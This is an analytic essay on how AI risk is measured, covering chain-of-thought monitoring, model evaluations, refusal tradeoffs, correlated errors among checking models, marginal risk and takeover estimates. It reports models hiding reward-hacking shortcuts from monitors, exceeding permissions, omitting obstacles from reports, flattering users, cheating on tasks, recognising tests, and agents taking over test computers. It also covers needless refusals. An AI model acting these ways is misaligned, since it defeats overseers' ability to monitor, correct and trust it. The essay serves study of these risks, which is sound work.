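The total number of shortcuts could have nearly halved or risen by a quarter. A rise seems more likely, because the features of the solutions are more direct evidence of what the model did than its choice of words, though still indirect. Unmentioned shortcuts increase in all three cases, and would have decreased only if the total had fallen by more than 69%. Google must have counted shortcuts to work out what share went unmentioned, and those counts would show how the total changed, except for any shortcuts its researchers missed.

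The penalty was probably the cause. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Even if the penalty had somewhat reduced the total, it would have carried a countervailing risk, because a monitor that reads the reasoning is more likely to miss a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention.

According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. But companies can break such a rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second such accident at the company.

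### Three OpenAI releases

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the company's most aligned, meaning that its behaviour best matches what people intend. After an incident that July in which AI models exploited flaws in the systems used to evaluate them, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that protect the public version and found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The company's safety overview says the new model is also much harder to talk into breaking its rules.

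However, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports from the same overview that the model's written reasoning is a substantially less reliable guide to its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The training that removed the first fault may not be the cause, since a more capable model may need to write less down. Anyone who depends on monitoring still has to weigh the two changes together, because a model that misbehaves less often may do more harm if people catch a much smaller share of its misbehaviour.

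In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that two newer models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The newer models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Someone who isn't told that a report used only nine of ten files may act on a wrong figure. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. This repair is quick, but it only helps where someone has added the instructions.

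OpenAI had to withdraw an earlier release because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The release, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, came out on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began removing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the added reward weakened the one that had limited flattery.

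The model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery, so the company had no measure of it to weigh against the favourable results. The users' approval was misleading because people enjoy being flattered.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

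Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse some harmless ones that look similar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous and developers can make the model strict or lenient.

| Setting | Dangerous requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 50 |
| Strict | 5 | 500 |

The strict setting prevents 15 dangerous answers but causes 450 needless refusals. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the answers would have helped someone make a weapon, but not if they would only have contained swear words. A refusal can also do harm, for example when a parent asks which household products are poisonous to a toddler. As with aircraft collision warnings, safe cases far outnumber dangerous ones, so even a small rate of false alarms produces many false alarms in total.

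Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the company's content rules more often than its predecessor, doing 4.1% worse on text and 9.6% worse on requests that included an image. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing* links this to a tension between following users' instructions and enforcing the rules, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully may also follow bad ones.

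OpenAI tried to avoid trading one failure for another by changing what it graded in training. Under the older method, the model learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answered in full or refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that grades the safety of the answer instead. For example, a question about how burglar alarms detect movement could come from a homeowner or a burglar, and the model usually can't tell which. It can explain the general principle to both and leave out anything that would mainly help a burglar.

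The reward multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, each between 0 and 1. For example, with invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer might get 1 × 0 = 0, a flat refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a useful answer without the dangerous details 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Training therefore favours the third response, which a model that can only answer in full or refuse cannot give.

Models trained in this way gave safer and more helpful answers to questions that could serve either a good or a bad purpose, and their remaining unsafe answers were less severe. The researchers compared GPT-5 with an older model, and also compared two otherwise similar models, each trained by one of the two methods. The second comparison is better evidence, because GPT-5 differed from the older model in many other respects. The change in training looks like what Graham and Wiener call a risk-superior move. However,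 OpenAI chose both the questions and the standard of safety, so the size of the gain may differ in other uses.

### Faults that fall together

Fixing one fault does not always make another worse. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although advising someone is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents that explain how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

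The researchers used separate audits of the models' behaviour to check for wider effects. Training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the audit results, so without the audits this narrow method would have looked like a success. The comparison suggests that teaching the reasons for good behaviour changes more than the one fault being measured, at least in those older models.

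In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, reported a wider search in which AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery, in small models that anyone can download. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Having ten measures makes side effects easier to see, because a method that reduces flattery can also be tested for its effect on deception. But the measures don't protect against failures that nobody has defined, and methods that work on small models may not work on large ones.

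According to Mowshowitz, Gemini 4 Argon invents facts less than a third as often as an earlier Gemini model, is less likely to persist with tasks it cannot do, and better resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. It also shows far more signs of recognising when it is being tested, which makes these improvements harder to interpret.

### Why one score is not enough

A risk ratio for a language model would need a single total, but the faults have no common unit. In an invented example, an old model takes 20 improper actions in 1,000 tasks and fails to mention 30 obstacles, while a new one takes 10 improper actions and fails to mention 45 obstacles. The number of faults rises from 50 to 55. If an improper action takes ten hours to fix and an omission takes one, the total repair time falls from 230 hours to 145. If an improper action takes one hour and an omission takes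 ten, it rises from 320 hours to 460. The right weights depend on the work, so a bank and a novelist could reasonably prefer different models.

The choice of predecessor can also make a new model look better than it is. Mowshowitz complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always won. Suppose a new model flatters users in 10% of conversations and invents facts in 5%, while one predecessor had rates of 15% and 3% and another had 8% and 9%. A company could report that the new model flatters users less often than the first and invents facts less often than the second, even though it invents facts more often than the first and flatters users more often than the second.

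A more serious difficulty is that models can recognise tests, which can bias every score in the same direction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, it will misbehave in 5% of them. If the next version recognises 90%, its score falls to 1%, even though it behaves the same for users. A model may also behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, and then the score is accurate. Mowshowitz finds evidence of both possibilities for Argon.

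To estimate total risk, even an accurate failure rate has to be multiplied by exposure. Gray Swan, an AI security company, used 25 scenarios to test how often models cheat on tasks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%.

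Suppose a business runs 10,000 agents, each with 20 chances to cheat per day. They would cheat 8,200 times a day at a rate of 4.1%, and 1,600 times at 0.8%. If use grew just over fivefold, it would cancel the gain from switching to the better model. Gray Swan therefore says the target rate should be very close to zero. However, its 25 scenarios can't represent all the work that agents do, and GPT-6.2 Astra's low score is for a different fault from the one OpenAI reported, which was failing to mention obstacles.

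### When different models make the same mistake

Businesses often use a second model to check the first, which works best if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

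The 60% applies only to questions that both models get wrong, so it does not show how often both are wrong. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of questions, and if they also choose their wrong answers at random, they give the same wrong answer on about 0.08%. Now suppose the second model is wrong 40% of the time when the first is wrong. Both are then wrong on 2% of questions, and at the measured rate of agreement they give the same wrong answer on 1.2%. A business that trusted any answer the models agreed on would accept about 14 times as many errors as it expected. Like the cars in a robotaxi fleet, the models can share a fault, even if they come from competing companies.

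In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that language models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, even after correcting for the fact that accurate models often agree because they are usually right. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A company that grades its new model with a similar one could therefore overlook faults they share.

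Some of the measured similarity may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake, and this happens more often as models improve. Both studies also used models that are now well over a year old, and multiple-choice questions are unlike the long tasks that agents do today. A business can test its own pair of models by giving both of them tasks whose answers experts have confirmed, then counting the errors that the second model fails to catch.

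## Frontier AI: comparing everyday benefits with rare catastrophes

Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day. People use them for ordinary work such as writing software, but the same models might help someone make a biological weapon, or might act against the people who run them. Experts can check a model's answers and count its mistakes, but they have no AI catastrophes to count because none has happened. The argument over a new model therefore often narrows to how much danger it would add to what already exists.

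### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond the harm people could already do with existing tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to analyse it for open models, which anyone can download and the developer therefore cannot take back. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists their six steps, which the table applies to an invented case.

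| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Criminals use a model to find flaws in hospital software, then lock patient records and demand a ransom |
| Existing risk | They already break into 100 hospitals a year with older tools |
| Existing defences | Backups and software updates defeat most attempts |
| Added harm | With the model, they would break into 130 |
| Difficulty of defending | Software suppliers use the same model to find and repair flaws, which cuts the number to 110 |
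| Uncertainty and assumptions | The estimate assumes that hospitals install repairs within a month |

The marginal risk is 10 break-ins a year, and the risk ratio is 1.1. If the suppliers worked faster than the criminals, the total could fall below 100, which would make the marginal risk negative.

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models for several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Earlier studies had disagreed partly because they covered different steps in assessing risk and made different assumptions. Showing that a chatbot can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, for instance, is weak evidence of added harm unless someone also tests people who have only a search engine. Models have become far more capable since that review, so its finding about the evidence is dated, but its steps for assessing risk are still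 useful.

### Small increases that add up

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. If a company compares each model with the one before it, the baseline rises along with the risk.

Suppose a company releases a model only if it raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by no more than 25% over the previous model. If twelve models in a row each raise it by 20%, they all pass, and the chance ends up about nine times what it was at the start (1.2^12 ≈ 8.9). If the company had instead compared every model with the starting level, it would have stopped at the second, which puts the chance 44% above that level (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

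Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, worries about this kind of drift. He describes a biology exercise in which teams of experts worked with Anthropic's newest model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model had not reached its next biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed it. He doubts the method would give advance warning of the model that finally makes a large difference.

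A fixed benchmark would help, and Anthropic has one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic considers whether a model could replace rare specialists whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit, for example if only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

Marginal risk can also fall to zero when two companies each use the other's model as the baseline. Suppose models A and B would each enable the same ten attacks. Neither adds any attacks once the other is available, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though there would be ten fewer attacks if neither model were available.

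### When a rival has already released a similar model

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July explains that the promise was dropped because, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

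The company still has to estimate absolute risk. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risk that remains after its safeguards, and it has promised to say when that risk is significant, even if its own contribution is relatively small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

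Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when a rival has released a similar model with weak safeguards, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

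The research centre GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports let Anthropic signal when it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the change as necessary flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

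OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the framework was still the basis of its approach.

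The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them. Whether Google itself adopts them may depend on what other developers do.

The companies have a point, since withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. But each company judges for itself whether such a model is available. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than the rival limits how far standards can fall, but it requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

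### Software flaws found and software flaws fixed

Software security is a good test of marginal risk because AI has already changed it measurably. A model that finds flaws in a program helps the program's owner repair them, but it also helps criminals, who could use them to steal data or take control of a machine.

Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI determined in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI still released both models, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

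Security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed.

Even at a steady share, the number of exploited flaws rises with the total, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, about twice as many as the same share of the previous year's total. That doesn't show that attacks have done twice as much damage, because attackers may have switched from old flaws to new ones without breaking into more computers, and one flaw in a widely used program can do more harm than hundreds in programs that hardly anyone runs.

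Repairs are falling behind in at least one large project. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the 5,083 were marked as fixed. Some repairs may be finished but not yet recorded, and some flaws may be trivial.

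Suppose AI raises the number of flaws found in a program from 100 a year to 1,000. If the maintainers can repair all 1,000 before attackers discover them, the program becomes much safer. If they can still repair only 100 a year, 900 remain unrepaired, and an attacker with a similar model can find the same ones. Harm depends on how many flaws attackers find before maintainers repair them, how many computers those flaws expose and what the attackers do next. Counting break-ins, stolen money and days of lost service would therefore measure harm better than counting flaws found, which is 1,000 in both cases.

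Developers can favour defenders by giving them a head start. Amodei says Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, so that many companies could secure their systems first. This plausibly helped, but he does not say how many break-ins it prevented.

### The break-even probability

Software attacks are frequent enough to count, but a catastrophe that has never happened is not. Suppose a technology saves 30,000 lives a year, through better diagnoses and safer cars for example, but adds a yearly probability p of an event that kills a billion people. Expected deaths equal the lives saved when:

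p × 1,000,000,000 = 30,000, so p = 3 in 100,000

| Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Average effect on lives | Chance of 50 years without the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 27,000 saved | 99.99% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 | None | 99.9% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 270,000 lost | 98.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 9.97 million lost | 61% |

The technology in the third row kills, on average, ten times as many people as it saves, yet it would very probably go 50 years without a catastrophe. The average also does not distinguish scattered deaths from a single disaster, which a frequency-consequence curve would do.

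We would need 100,000 years without the event to show with 95% confidence that p is below 3 in 100,000, by the rule that Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths.

Counting conversations instead of years doesn't solve the problem, because the conditions for a catastrophe hardly ever arise in ordinary use. A billion people asking for recipes and computer code doesn't test whether a terrorist group could use a model to build a weapon. Developers also replace the models every few months, so a good record with one model may not apply to the next.

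Analysts can instead break the event into steps and estimate the probability of each. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of starting a catastrophe, a 10% chance that such a model would try, a 10% chance that it would get past the safeguards, and a 30% chance that a billion people would then die. Multiplying the four gives 3 in 100,000, which is the break-even point. If each true probability is three times the estimate, the overall probability is 81 times as high, or about 1 in 400.

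Estimates of this kind can also go wrong because a safeguard isn't running. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that the filters had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. An analyst who assumed the filters covered everyone would have underestimated the chance of getting past them.

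### Disputed estimates

Some researchers put the danger far above any such break-even point. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models from human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes for better but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic government action.

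Christiano reasons from how models behave now. He argues that reward hacking is getting worse and that penalties sometimes make it cleverer instead of stopping it. He also points to an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running the test. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Those exceptions are large, so the incident is good evidence that models can break out of a test but much weaker evidence about how often a break-out would lead to a takeover.

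In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on such numbers. AI has never wiped out humanity or come close, so there are no past frequencies to use. There is also no tested theory for calculating the probability, as there is for asteroid strikes. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check a forecaster's skill at predicting events this rare.

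Forecasters disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a 2022 tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of this happening by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

But even the lower estimate would matter. Spread evenly over 78 years, 0.38% is about 5 in 100,000 a year, which is above the break-even point in the example, and extinction would kill about eight times as many people. Ignoring the estimates would in practice mean treating the probability as zero, which is also a guess. A government that distrusts every estimate can still choose measures that make sense across most of the range of estimates, such as requiring companies to report incidents and admit outside reviewers.

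A third group stresses the people who die while a useful technology is held back. In the example, 30,000 people die because of a one-year delay, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the overall chance of the catastrophe by more than 3 in 100,000. Someone who shares Christiano's fears would easily accept the delay. If AI could instead prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half the worldwide total, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than three percentage points.

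The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a case of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will eventually die without a medical breakthrough. He finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, though he sees value in a short pause just before full use. The result depends on AI greatly extending life and on counting only people already alive. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss and a few years of delay matter relatively little.

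### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can at least check a company's reasoning. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly. It considers the expected harm from known misalignment low, and thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic has overlooked severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere. It concludes that safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe caused by known misalignment, but are only "somewhat likely" to stop one caused by overlooked misalignment.

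Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

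Limited ability becomes a weaker reason to expect a low risk of catastrophe as models improve. In the four-step calculation, if the chance that a model is capable of starting a catastrophe rises from 1% to 50%, the final probability becomes 50 times as high, unless training or safeguards improve too. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

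The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review, which dealt with AI that speeds up AI research and so could bring every other danger closer. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for this risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

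That threshold is hard to apply. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. But that estimate was for a different, internal model, and faster research does not necessarily double the rate of improvement. Anthropic had also clarified in July that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research dramatically while other factors slowed it, leaving overall progress no faster than before. Anthropic could therefore come to depend heavily on AI for its research without ever crossing the threshold.
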